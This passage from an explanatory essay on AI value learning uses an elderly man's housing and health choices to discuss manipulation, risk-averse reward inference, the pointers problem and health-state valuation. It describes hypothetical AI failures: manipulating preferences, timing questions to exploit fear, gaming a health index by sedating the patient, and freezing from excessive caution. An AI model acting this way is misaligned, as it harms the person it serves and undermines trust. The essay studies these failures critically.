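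Asking people again later gives them time to reflect and gives outside influence time to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. If Miriam's father chose the care home because a persuasive AI had talked him into it, he might well give a different answer in the spring.

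That supports waiting only indirectly, because the study didn't measure whether people's later opinions were better considered. Some of what faded may have been useful information. Waiting also doesn't help if he talks to the same AI every day, since it can renew its influence. He may also fall in the meantime. People often change their answers without being manipulated, so a changed answer doesn't prove manipulation. The AI could treat the change as a reason to look into what happened between the two interviews, and put off decisions he couldn't reverse.

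None of these precautions works if people stop paying attention. Every reversed question, second asker and repeat interview uses up some of their patience, and a tired person who agrees to everything gives the AI very little information. It makes sense to reserve the full procedure for major decisions, such as selling the flat, and to ask about minor ones, such as lunch, in the ordinary way.

### Acting while the candidates disagree

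An AI often has to act before it knows which candidate objective is right. Cautious planning limits the damage by favouring actions that are acceptable under all plausible candidates. It also makes a distorted answer less harmful, because one answer rarely rules out every candidate under which a harmful action is unacceptable.

The idea goes back to inverse reward design. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combines it with the question-asking version that Mindermann and colleagues developed. The agent draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior and scores each option under all of them. Liampas tried two ways of combining the scores:

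Worst case = lowest score under any sampled reward function

Penalised score = average score − k · variance of the scores

The variance measures how much the candidates disagree, and k sets how much the agent dislikes disagreement.

Suppose Miriam's father has chosen the care home in answer to a neutral question, which leaves the AI 76 percent sure that he puts health first. With invented values for four options and k = 1, the scores are:

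| Option | If health comes first | If independence comes first | Average | Worst case | Penalised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care home | 10 | −10 | 5.2 | −10 | −67.8 |
| Flat with rails and an alarm | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Flat with no changes | −8 | 2 | −5.6 | −8 | −23.8 |
| A room with a cousin he detests | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

An AI that maximises the average sends him to the care home. Under both cautious rules, the AI chooses the rails and alarm, which suit him reasonably well either way.

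If the rails aren't available, the worst-case rule leaves him in his unsafe flat, even though the care home is probably much better for him. The variance penalty instead sends him to the cousin, the worst option on average, because all the candidate objectives give it the same low score. Liampas mentions this danger, that an agent with too large a penalty may prefer a harm it is certain about. A milder version is "blindness to success", in which the agent avoids uncertainty so thoroughly that it ignores its goal.

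Liampas tested the rules with a simulated robot on a grid and simulated answers. A variance penalty with k = 1 gave the best balance of safety and reward. With k = 100, or with the worst of 100 sampled reward functions, the robot tended to stay near its starting point. Setting k = 1 may not work as well elsewhere, because multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies their average by ten but their variance by a hundred.

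Caution was most useful when the robot encountered new features. The sampled reward functions disagreed about these features, so the cautious robot avoided them. While it was still very unsure, the variance of its reward was little more than half that of a robot that maximised the average. As it learned more from the answers, the two robots' performance became similar, so the loss of reward from caution was mostly temporary.

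The AI can only be cautious about disagreements between the candidates it has. In the example, rails and an alarm score 4 under both candidates. But Miriam's father may care most about not being a burden to his daughter, who would have to come over whenever the alarm went off. If no candidate includes this concern, the option looks perfectly safe. Adding a "none of these" candidate stops the AI from treating agreement among the others as certainty.

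Planning for such a candidate is difficult, because an unlisted objective could make any option terrible. An AI that planned for the worst case would do nothing, which would leave him in an unsafe flat. A more useful policy is to give extra weight to options that people can undo. The family can take the rails down again if they turn out to be a mistake, and a trial month in a care home lets him find out what it is like while he still has the flat. Before doing anything irreversible, the AI should also ask him whether there is something important it hasn't mentioned.

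### Where help becomes manipulation

Miriam's father may not know that one of his tablets causes most of his falls, and he would be right to change his mind if an AI told him. An obvious rule is that an AI may correct people's factual mistakes but must not try to change their values.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this rule. One part of the test presents models with a person who has to choose between an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromic numbers, and a conventional benefit such as money. A model loses points if it steers the person towards the money. In another part, a model gains points for correcting a false statement without being asked. A third tests whether models ask for crucial information that a request leaves out.

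| What the test measures | Average score of 20 models |
| --- | --- |
| Respecting unusual values | 41.6% |
| Correcting a false statement | 30.7% |
| Asking for missing information | 12.8% |

All of these models are now out of date. Respecting people's values and asking about their wishes were also different skills. Anthropic's models had the lowest average on unusual values (23.3 percent), but one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had by far the highest score for asking questions (66.9 percent). That score fell after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit.

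The score for unusual values is hard to interpret. Sturgeon and colleagues read samples of the replies and thought the models generally did accept unusual values. Another AI, OpenAI's o3, scored the replies. Across the whole benchmark, it agreed with the average human rater more closely than the raters agreed with one another. People evidently have different ideas about what supports someone's control over their own life, and any test of manipulation will reflect the ideas of whoever wrote it.

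The rule itself also fails because most of what people want depends on what they believe. By de Font-Reaulx's formula, telling a smoker the medical facts changes the value of smoking, and an AI can choose which facts to mention. Everything the doctor said about broken hips may have been true, yet it made Miriam's father more willing to go into the care home. An equally true account of how people fare after leaving their homes might have made him less willing. People also can't be relied on to notice when the facts are wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

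A better test is whether the person would approve of the influence if they knew how it worked. Miriam's father would probably be glad to learn about the tablets, and angry to learn that an AI had timed its question for the moment when he was most afraid. But an AI can also influence whether he approves. Bob, for example, approves of the AI that changed him, though he would have objected before the change.

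Calling the influence on Bob manipulation is a value judgement, because it implies that his new preferences shouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by keeping every number in Bob's example and changing only the story, so that the influence seems desirable. An AI therefore can't tell manipulation from acceptable influence by studying how people's preferences change. It has to know something about what people value before it can tell which ways of asking are acceptable, but it is asking in order to learn what they value.

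This objection rules out a complete definition of manipulation, but it weakens the precautions less. People without such a definition still manage to help friends whose wishes change, so Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that an AI could too. Many cases are also clear enough to settle in advance. Hardly anyone wants an AI to lie to them, hide an option or wait until they are frightened, and Miriam's father can add rules of his own, such as never asking him about the flat in front of his daughter. An AI could also influence his choice of rules, so it should ask for them before it has anything to gain from his answer.

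## Why direct questions do not settle what health or well-being is

Suppose an AI takes all these precautions. It asks Miriam's father what he wants on a calm day, before anyone knows what the flat or the care home would cost, and he says that above all he wants to be healthy. He means it, and he isn't wrong about himself. The AI still has to work out what he was talking about, and three separate claims suggest that this will be hard:

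- Nobody can observe health directly, so doctors have to infer it.
- No list of observable signs is complete, so a person can have good readings and poor health.
- People can't define health precisely enough to settle cases they have never met.

Each claim could be true without the others. Nobody can see temperature, but physicists can define it and thermometers measure it well. Lawyers can define murder, although no fixed list of clues identifies every murder. Most English speakers can't state the rules of English grammar, yet they notice at once when someone breaks them. If health were only hidden, the AI would just need a better instrument. But health and well-being seem to be all three: hidden, hard to list and hard to define. A method that solves one of these problems may therefore fail because of another.

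### Valuing what one cannot observe

Statisticians treat a latent variable such as health as a hidden cause of the things they can measure:

reading = effect of health + effect of everything else

A doctor infers that a patient's health has improved when his blood pressure falls, he takes longer walks and his pain eases, because better health is the most common reason for such changes. The inference is sound as long as these signs change for the usual reasons, but it fails when someone changes them directly, as when a child holds a thermometer against a radiator to get a day off school.

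John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that nearly everything people value is a latent variable. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes an idealised person who carries a model of the world in their head, made up of causes and effects. The person sees a few of the variables in this model, such as patterns of light, and infers the rest, such as trees, cars and other people's moods. They choose the action a with the highest value of

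E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here X stands for everything in the person's model, u(X) is how good they consider the world X describes, and E is the average over what they think might be the case. The term do(a) means that the person brings a about, rather than just learning that it happened. Because u depends mostly on things the person infers, they may never find out how well their own values have been satisfied. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily somewhere, which is different from wanting to believe it.

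An AI that asks people to compare outcomes learns about their beliefs. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. If one world contains a genocide in a distant country that the pictures don't show, people rank it as highly as an identical world without the genocide. If a few pictures do show mass graves, probably in a news broadcast, people rank that world low. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

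The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank them. Wentworth objects that people can't foresee all the consequences of an AI's actions, and that their model of the world may be wrong. An action may not even fit into that model. For example, a premodern thinker could not have ranked a plan that involved genetic engineering.

To serve what people value, as opposed to what they believe, the AI has to know which things in the world correspond to the variables in their heads. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Some variables, such as trees, have a good match in the world. Trees form a repeating pattern that even an alien would find useful, because examining one tree helps to predict what others will be like. Other variables match nothing, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI adopts this person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions,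 but its own model contains no ghosts whose happiness it could increase.

The word "health" could refer to something real, as "tree" does, to nothing real, as "ghost" does, or to something in between. A seventeenth-century patient might have asked his doctor to restore the balance of his humours, the four fluids that physicians of the time believed in. A modern doctor couldn't do that, because the humours don't exist, but would still know roughly how to help him. This suggests that the patient wanted something real but had a bad theory of it. Present-day patients may have a bad theory of health too.

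Wentworth's argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiments. It is strong because it assumes a person who reasons perfectly. The earlier difficulties came from people's mistakes, such as forgetting objectives or defending answers they never gave, but the pointers problem would remain even if people made no mistakes.

### Two ways to the same score

The simplest way to make health measurable is a component index, a score built by weighting measurable parts. Suppose an AI measures Miriam's father's blood pressure, mobility and pain, each on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better. It asks him how much each one matters and arrives at

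Index = 0.3 · blood pressure + 0.3 · mobility + 0.4 · freedom from pain

The AI then finds two ways to improve his score. One is a treatment that repairs his hip over several months. The other is a sedative that lowers his blood pressure by calming him. It also stops him minding the pain, so he reports little of it and does better on the mobility test, in which a nurse asks him to stand up and walk across the room.

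| | Now | After the treatment | On the sedative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood pressure | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Mobility | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Freedom from pain | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Index | 39 | 74 | 74 |
| What he does between tests | Reads, phones his daughter | Reads, phones his daughter, goes out | Sits in a chair |

The sedative is cheaper and works today, so an AI that maximises the index will choose it.

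More questions about the parts would not help. The AI could ask whether he wants lower blood pressure and how much more pain he would accept in order to walk farther. He could answer truthfully and consistently, and the AI could adjust its weights to match. But the three readings are the same for both options, so any formula that uses only those readings will give them the same score, whatever its weights.

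He would see the difference immediately if the AI described his afternoons. But someone has to know that alertness matters before anyone asks about it. An AI that takes his health to be these three readings has no reason to mention his afternoons, just as the AI in Wentworth's example has no reason to point out the genocide.

Once somebody does notice, the AI can add a fourth part to the index, such as a short memory quiz every morning, but each repair like this deals only with a failure that someone has already thought of. The quiz rules out giving him the sedative beforehand, but not afterward. If the AI tests him at random times instead, the easiest way to get a high score might be to give him a stimulant or coach him for the quiz.

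Despite examples like these, a list of measurements could still work if making the man healthy were the easiest way to score well on it. Twenty varied measurements, some taken without warning, would be much harder to fake than three. The number needed depends on how many ways the AI can find to change the readings, so a list that is safe with a weak system may be unsafe with a strong one.

### Asking about health itself

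An AI could try to avoid the problem by asking people whether they value their health itself, and not just these readings. Miriam's father says yes, so the AI should no longer treat the index as the objective. It may have expected this answer, because de Font-Reaulx's method lets an AI infer that people value health from their dislike of flu and scorpions. Either way, the AI still has to work out what the word "health" applies to.

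Suppose an AI asks someone whether he values health, and it considers three candidates for what he means by health: that his body works as human bodies normally do, that he can do the things that matter to him, or that he feels well. He is equally likely to say yes whichever he means, so his answer can show that he values health, but its expected information gain about what he means is zero.

In familiar cases this hardly matters, because the three candidates give the same answer. A man with pneumonia has lungs that don't work normally, can't do much and feels terrible. An AI is likely to face cases where their answers differ. It might be able to offer a drug that removes grief after a death in the family, an implant that keeps a person's heart going better than any natural heart, or a treatment that slows ageing. Most people have never needed an opinion on whether these would make someone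 healthier.

The AI can't just ask him for a definition either. If he says health is "everything working as it should", the AI has to find out what "should" means. If he says it is "feeling well and being able to get about", the sedative may satisfy that definition. A definition people make up on the spot covers the cases they happen to be thinking of and may miss others.

### What philosophers have offered

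Philosophers have spent decades looking for better definitions. Christopher Boorse proposed in the 1970s that health is normal biological functioning. Each part of the body typically contributes something to survival and reproduction, and a person is healthy if every part does this at least as efficiently as is typical for people of the same sex and a similar age. On this view, health is a biological fact that a doctor can establish without asking what the patient wants from life.

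Lennart Nordenfelt, a Swedish philosopher, defined health by what a person can do. Someone is healthy if they are able, in ordinary circumstances, to reach their vital goals, meaning those that they must reach to be at least minimally happy over the long run. The condition of a person's organs matters because it affects this ability. The two definitions agree about pneumonia and disagree about many other things:

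| Case | Boorse | Nordenfelt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A man of 80 has joints typical of his age but can't climb the stairs to his flat | Healthy | Unhealthy, if living there is one of his vital goals |
| A young woman is infertile and has never wanted children | Unhealthy | Healthy |
| Miriam's father sits in his chair all day on the sedative | Unhealthy, because his brain functions below the normal level | Unhealthy, unless the drug has also changed what he needs to be happy |

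Both definitions have trouble with some of these cases. Boorse's implies that nothing is wrong with an old man's knees if most old men's knees are in the same condition. Under Nordenfelt's, lowering someone's ambitions can restore their health, which makes it a dangerous definition to give an AI that can influence what people want.

For well-being, there are three main kinds of theory. Hedonists think that a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire theorists think that it goes well if the person gets what they want, and many of them count only what the person would want if they were well informed. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not they enjoy or want them. Suppose the sedative leaves Miriam's father mildly content:

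| Theory | Is he better off on the sedative? |
| --- | --- |
| Hedonism | Yes, if he feels better overall than he did before |
| Desire theory | No, if he still wants to see his friends; possibly yes, if the drug has removed that wish |
| Objective list | No, because he has lost his friends and interests |

Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, doubts that one theory can cover every use of "well-being". She argues that the word expresses several concepts and that context determines which one applies. A nurse, a social worker and an old friend might all ask Miriam's father how he is doing. The nurse wants to know whether he is in pain, the social worker whether he can cope alone, and the friend whether he is happy with how his life has turned out. One truthful answer might not serve all three. If Alexandrova is right, an AI can't learn one concept of well-being and apply it everywhere,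 because it has to know what each judgement is for.

### If one of these definitions is right

A reductionist would reply that philosophers' failure to agree so far doesn't show that there is nothing to find. People valued and talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O. They couldn't have defined it, and some of their theories about it were wrong, but the word still referred to a definite substance. Health may likewise turn out to be whatever Boorse says it is, or something that a future biologist will describe better.

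If so, much of the difficulty would disappear. People's inability to define health would matter no more than their inability to give the formula for water. An AI could work out what health is by studying biology, and measure it better than any patient could report it. It wouldn't need to ask Miriam's father what health is, only how much he cares about it compared with other things, and comparisons are good at revealing that.

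The analogy with water has a weakness. Chemists found one structure shared by nearly everything people called water, but the conditions people call healthy may share no such structure. If they share none, biology can't settle which of them the word "healthy" covers. Boorse's definition and Nordenfelt's both fit the ordinary cases well, and it isn't clear what discovery would decide between them.

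Even a correct theory of health tells the AI what people want only if they want health in that sense. Suppose scientists establish that Boorse is right. Miriam's father could accept this and say, "Then it isn't health I care about. I want to be able to climb my stairs." He would have learned that "health" was the wrong word for what he wants, which would show the AI that his original answer was misleading.

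Acting on the reductionist's position is also risky before anyone knows which definition is right. An AI confident in hedonism might sedate Miriam's father and treat his earlier objections as mistakes about what is good for him. The candidate definitions give similar advice in ordinary medicine, so an AI could follow the wrong one for years without anyone noticing, until it could do something extraordinary.

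### Trading off 136 aspects of well-being

Economists have tried to avoid definitions by asking people to make choices. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, wanted to build an index of well-being that governments could use alongside GDP. They assumed that well-being depends on a number of fundamental aspects, and that small changes in it follow

change in well-being ≈ weight₁ · change in aspect₁ + weight₂ · change in aspect₂ + …

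To use this formula, they needed a list of aspects and a weight for each. They searched major works in philosophy, psychology and economics, added ideas of their own, and arrived at 136 aspects. These included health, happiness, freedom of choice, sleep and being remembered after death. They divided religion into 15 aspects, such as having people around who share one's values.

They then gave online questionnaires to Americans and analysed the answers of 4,608. Each person saw 30 imaginary choices. In a typical one, Option 1 might make their health "somewhat" better and Option 2 their sleep "much" better over the next four years, with everything else the same. Each choice involved between two and six aspects, selected at random, and people said whether they preferred an option slightly, somewhat or much. The researchers used these answers to estimate how strongly each aspect affected people's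 choices.

| Aspect | Rank among 108 personal aspects |
| --- | --- |
| The overall well-being of you and your family | 1 |
| The happiness of your family | 2 |
| Your health | 3 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 4 |
| Your mental health | 7 |
| Your satisfaction with your life | 11 |
| How happy you feel | 39 |
| Not being in pain | 49 |
| Not feeling anxious | 92 |

People gave a lot of weight to things that surveys of well-being usually leave out, such as family, morality and security. Feeling happy ranked well down the list, which counts against hedonism as a description of what people say they want. An AI that built its index from the usual questions about happiness and life satisfaction would miss much of what these people chose.

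An AI can learn less from the result about what health or well-being is. Health came third, but the researchers used the phrase "your health" and left each person to interpret it. Well-being itself came first. Benjamin and colleagues included such broad items on purpose, to see whether one question could stand in for the whole index, but that ranking would not help an AI learn what well-being consists of.

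The aspects also overlap. If someone chooses better health over better sleep with everything else held equal, their pain, energy and mental health are supposed to stay the same, so it is hard to imagine what has improved. Benjamin and colleagues were aware of this, and found that leaving out some of the aspects that might overlap made no meaningful difference to the weights. This suggests that the overlap didn't distort the weights, but it doesn't show what people had in mind when they chose better health.

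The researchers acknowledge that "no one knows which fundamental aspects" make up well-being, although their index requires a list that leaves nothing out and counts nothing twice. They call the assumption that hypothetical choices reveal true preferences "surely wrong", but prefer it to relying on experts. People gave little or negative weight to social status and to power over others, possibly because they reported the preferences they would like to have. The weights are averages across people and apply only to small changes, whereas an AI might consider large changes to one person's life.

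The weights also depended on the kind of choice. When people voted on policies that would affect everyone in the country, freedom of choice rose from ninth place to first. The two sets of weights were still similar overall, with a correlation of 0.81.

### Putting a number on a state of health

Health economists have the narrower task of expressing different health benefits in one unit, so that public health services can compare a drug that relieves pain with one that lengthens life. Many of these services use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Patients rate each of these five dimensions from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems, or unable to do it). The five ratings form a profile, such as 11111 for someone with no problems, and there are 3,125 possible profiles.

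ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), an announcement by a professional society for health economists, explains how a table called a value set turns each profile into one number. Full health is worth 1 and being dead 0. Multiplying the number by the years a patient spends in that health state gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so two years at 0.7 are worth 1.4 QALYs.

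The numbers come from the public, through a method called time trade-off. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks a person to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer then offers a shorter life in full health and changes its length until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven healthy years, the state is worth 7/10, or 0.7. If the person would rather die at once than live in the state, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones, so that the person has healthy years to give up. A person who finds four healthy years as good as all twenty gives the state a value of (4 − 10)/10, or −0.6.

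In the latest British study, *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 health states, mostly by video call. Each participant valued ten states, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary of the study. Participants could mark values they wanted to reconsider, and the researchers left those out. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate values for the other 3,023 states.

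The new table replaces one based on interviews from the 1990s, which used a three-level version of the questionnaire. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, compares the two. Pain is still the biggest concern. Anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for more, and mobility and self-care for less. The values of mild and moderate states are higher on average and closer together.

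These changes affect which medicines patients can get. Suppose the value of a health state rises from 0.7 in the old table to 0.8 in the new one, while the value of a milder state rises from 0.9 to 0.92. A cancer drug that gives someone an extra year in the worse state now gains 0.8 QALYs instead of 0.7. A drug that moves someone from the worse state to the milder one for a year gains 0.12 instead of 0.2. ISPOR reports on a study that found this pattern after recalculating 39 past decisions by NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. With the new table, the QALYs gained from cancer drugs rose by 12.5 percent on average. For non-cancer drugs that improve life without prolonging it, they fell by 37.5 percent. In its consultation on the change, NICE reported that the cost per QALY of medicines that don't lengthen life rose by an average of 59 percent.

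*NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the trade association of the British pharmaceutical industry, reports that NICE decided to adopt the new table on 27 August 2026. Only the public's trade-offs and the method of eliciting them have changed, while patients' answers to the questionnaire and the effects of the drugs stay the same.

It is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the public's views and how much from the method. NICE argues that what people consider important about their health has probably changed since the 1990s, along with medicine and the population. OHE points out that the questionnaire and the interview procedure also changed. An earlier study of the five-level questionnaire, *Valuing health-related quality of life*, suggests that the procedure matters a lot. It used data from 996 people in England and put the worst possible state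 at −0.285, while the new British study puts the same state at −0.567. Independent reviewers criticised the earlier study's data and modelling, though its authors disputed some of the criticism.

Health preferences differ between studies even when researchers use the same procedure. *Do health preferences differ among Asian populations?* compares 11 studies that followed one protocol. On average, two studies differed significantly on 9.3 of 20 weights, although people in all of them tended to put mobility first. An AI can't look up the correct weights for health, because they vary with the population and with the way researchers ask.

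People may consider more than health when they answer. *Time trade-off with someone to live for* (Hansen, Stavem and Rand, 2021) reports that some people consider other parts of their lives when they decide how many years to give up. A mother may refuse to give up any years because she wants to see her children grow up. Her answer makes the health state look better than she thinks it is.

OHE describes another discrepancy. Time trade-off questions are about people's own lives, and the table built from the answers favours treatments that prolong life. But when researchers ask how the health service should treat people at the end of life, many say it should prioritise improving their quality of life over extending it. People can consistently hold both views because the questions differ. This fits Alexandrova's idea that the purpose of a judgement determines what it is about.

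### Dimensions that the questionnaire leaves out

Miriam's father might score well on the EQ-5D-5L while taking the sedative. He could report no pain, no anxiety, no trouble walking or washing, and perhaps no problem with his usual activities, because he no longer wants to do any. The questionnaire has no dimension for tiredness or clear thinking.

Researchers fill such gaps with extra dimensions called bolt-ons. *Comparative performance of EQ-5D-5L bolt-ons in China and the Netherlands* (Cho, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 9,025 people: vision, hearing, breathing, sleep, tiredness, social relationships, self-confidence, and memory or cognition. On the original five dimensions, 45 percent of the Chinese participants and 32 percent of the Dutch ones reported no problems. Participants also rated their overall health from 0 to 100. The original five dimensions explained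 25 percent of the variation in these ratings in China and 37 percent in the Netherlands. Of the bolt-ons, tiredness and self-confidence improved the prediction most. A statistical analysis of which answers go together separated all eight bolt-ons from the original five dimensions.

The questionnaire doesn't necessarily miss two thirds of health, because people use a scale from 0 to 100 differently and part of the unexplained variation is noise. Culture may also play a part, as Cho and colleagues cite studies in which Chinese ideas of health include things like food and the weather. But the added questions clearly pick up real problems. *The added value of the cognition, dining, gastrointestinal problems, sleep and tiredness bolt-ons* reports that 38.8 percent of patients with coeliac disease had a perfect profile on the original questionnaire, and only 7.4 percent still had one after researchers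 added all five bolt-ons. *Psychometric validation of a cognition and social participation bolt-on for the EQ-5D-5L* found a small effect among German health workers who had caught COVID-19, with cognition reducing the share of perfect profiles from 18.8 to 14.8 percent.

Researchers add questions when they find a group of patients whose problems the questionnaire misses. The question added for coeliac patients is about eating out, which would not suit a questionnaire for everyone. *Exploring potential EQ-5D bolt-on dimensions with a qualitative approach* describes interviews in Hong Kong which suggest that the right additions may vary between communities. Researchers also disagree about the wording. One summary in *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* (2026), from a society for quality-of-life research, reports 52 versions of the question about cognition alone.

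More dimensions also make the weighting harder. Adding eight dimensions with five levels each would raise the number of possible profiles from 3,125 to more than a billion. Cho and colleagues note that nobody has yet produced a value set for these additions, so a questionnaire that includes them can record that a patient is exhausted, but that answer can't yet change the patient's score.

Health services can use an incomplete questionnaire because doctors decide what counts as a treatment before anyone calculates a score. A company could not get a sedative approved as a cure for a bad hip by showing that patients who take it complain less. An AI that searches every available action for the highest score does not rule out such options unless someone designs it to.

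### Patients and the public

An AI also has to decide whose opinion of an illness to use. British values for health states come from members of the public, most of whom have never been in the states they judge. Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, call it a near-universal finding that patients mostly value their own health more highly than the public values the same EQ-5D state. Mental health may be an exception. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* cites evidence that people who have had mental health problems sometimes give such states lower values than the public does, although that research used imaginary states.

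When patients and the public both judge imaginary health states, most of the gap between their values seems to vanish. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a study about dementia, cites a review that found almost identical values overall. But with time trade-off, the patients' values were lower than the public's. The study lists several possible reasons for the differences. Patients may understand the description differently because they know things about living with an illness that it leaves out. Their standards may have shifted, so a 7 out of 10 no longer means what it did. They may also have adapted by finding new ways to do things or new things to enjoy. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that the measurement methods explain most of the discrepancy.

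These explanations call for different responses from an AI. Miriam's father might now rate life in a wheelchair at 0.4, while people who use wheelchairs rate it at 0.8. If he doesn't know how well they manage, the AI should tell him or introduce him to someone who uses a wheelchair. If they have stopped wanting what they can no longer have, their 0.8 is a poor guide to what he would be giving up. If they just use the scale differently, the two numbers don't conflict. To choose between these explanations, the AI would need to know whether a person who adapts to a disability has recovered some of their health or has learned to live well without it. Boorse and Nordenfelt would give different answers, and Miriam's father has probably never considered the question.

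## Learning a concept that people cannot spell out

Miriam's father can't define health, but if someone described his days on the sedative to him, he would probably say at once that a man living that way wasn't well. So an AI might learn what he means by "health" without a definition. It could ask him to judge many cases, or ask what he pays attention to when making decisions that matter to him. It could also look for a concept of health that it has already learned elsewhere, or help him think before he answers.

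### Many cases instead of one goal

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) assume that human values are too complex to state as simple rules. By values they mean all of a person's detailed preferences, not general goals such as happiness or loyalty. People who can't report the rules behind their judgements may still judge particular cases well. Irving and Askell would therefore ask people many questions about whether an action or outcome is better or worse, and train a model to predict the answers. The model would then have the same "fuzzy access to approximate rules" that people have.

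An AI could show Miriam's father pairs of imaginary weeks and ask which he prefers. In one week he has no pain but dozes through every afternoon, and in the other his hip aches but he plays cards with a neighbour. After a few hundred such pairs, the AI might learn to give weight to alertness. Nobody would have to list alertness first, as they would for a component index. But the AI can learn only from what the descriptions contain, so some of them have to mention how he spends his afternoons.

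The OPEN study offers some support for asking people about cases, because readers' choices were a better guide than their own rankings. For the method as a whole, Irving and Askell could point only to successes on simple tasks, such as Atari games and basic robotics. They also warn that an AI can't learn values separately from facts. For example, a rule that mentions gender works only if the AI can recognise gender. They cite a study of commercial programs that were wrong for about 1 percent of white men but up to 34 percent of black women. A concept of health that an AI learned mainly from young people's cases might fail an old man in the same way.

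Even a perfect record of old cases may not settle a new one. Robert Miles makes this argument in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, a short post about a plan to teach an AI people's concepts without teaching it their values. Under that plan, engineers train the AI on factual questions, such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal, and leave out questions such as whether to go ahead with a scheme. The AI can then tell people truthfully what a scheme would lead to, and people use their own values to decide. Miles objects as follows:

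1. A capable AI may propose schemes that lead to situations very unlike those in its training questions.
2. When a situation is strange enough, people's concepts no longer clearly apply to it, so people revise them.
3. How they revise them depends on what they care about.
4. The factual questions leave out what people care about, so an AI could learn people's present concepts perfectly and still be unable to predict the revised ones.

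The concept of death illustrates this. For most of history, a person's heart and brain stopped working within minutes of each other, so a definition based on either one fitted every case. Ventilators then allowed a heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped. Doctors and lawyers could not use records of earlier deaths to decide whether such a patient was dead, so they had to consider what matters about being alive.

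The post sketches this argument without proving it, and the argument doesn't apply to everything new. A new type of artificial hip, for example, doesn't make it unclear what health is. The problem arises only when something new separates things that have always occurred together, as a drug that removes grief would.

The objection is also weaker against Irving and Askell's method than against purely factual questions. They ask people what is better or worse, so the answers contain information about values. They also expect the questions to change as the AI learns to do new things, so the AI could ask about the grief drug once it could make one. But Miriam's father may never have thought about such a drug and might form his opinion while answering. The AI would then have his first attempt at extending the concept, which he might revise the following week.

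### What people pay attention to

People may have thought more carefully about their past decisions than about their answers to a stranger's questions. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people what they pay attention to when they make choices that matter to them. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the paper defines values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, wanting a place quiet enough for an intimate talk reflects a value, but checking that it is open does not.

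This makes vague words more specific. Klingefjord and colleagues show that "honesty" can refer to several values. One person attends to how strong the evidence for a claim is, another to how a listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are. "Health" probably varies in the same way. If Miriam's father remembered giving up a strong painkiller because he could no longer follow the plot of a book, the AI would learn that alertness matters to him without asking about it.

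The researchers tried the method on 500 Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and political affiliation:

1. Each participant picked one of three messages that a chatbot might receive. A Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a son who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.
2. GPT-4 asked the participant what a chatbot should consider in its reply. When people answered with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan protected, when they had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to.
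3. GPT-4 summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit.
4. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.
5. Where most participants agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. Each arrow applies only in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

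The researchers call the result a moral graph. It contained 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes. To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. If some people judge value A wiser than B, and others judge C wiser than A, C also gets credit from the people who chose A over B.

Ninety-seven percent of participants arrived at a values card, including some who started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". When the researchers showed people where their value was in the graph, 89 percent thought its position was fair. The ranking may also have reflected relevant experience. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". This value rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is weak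 evidence because it comes from one value on one topic.

People's approval of their cards is weak evidence that the cards are accurate, since the choice blindness experiments found that people will defend answers they never gave. The arrows are even more doubtful, because Klingefjord and colleagues told GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. People who said yes may only have found the story convincing. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result, and that they don't know how easily a good story could sway people.

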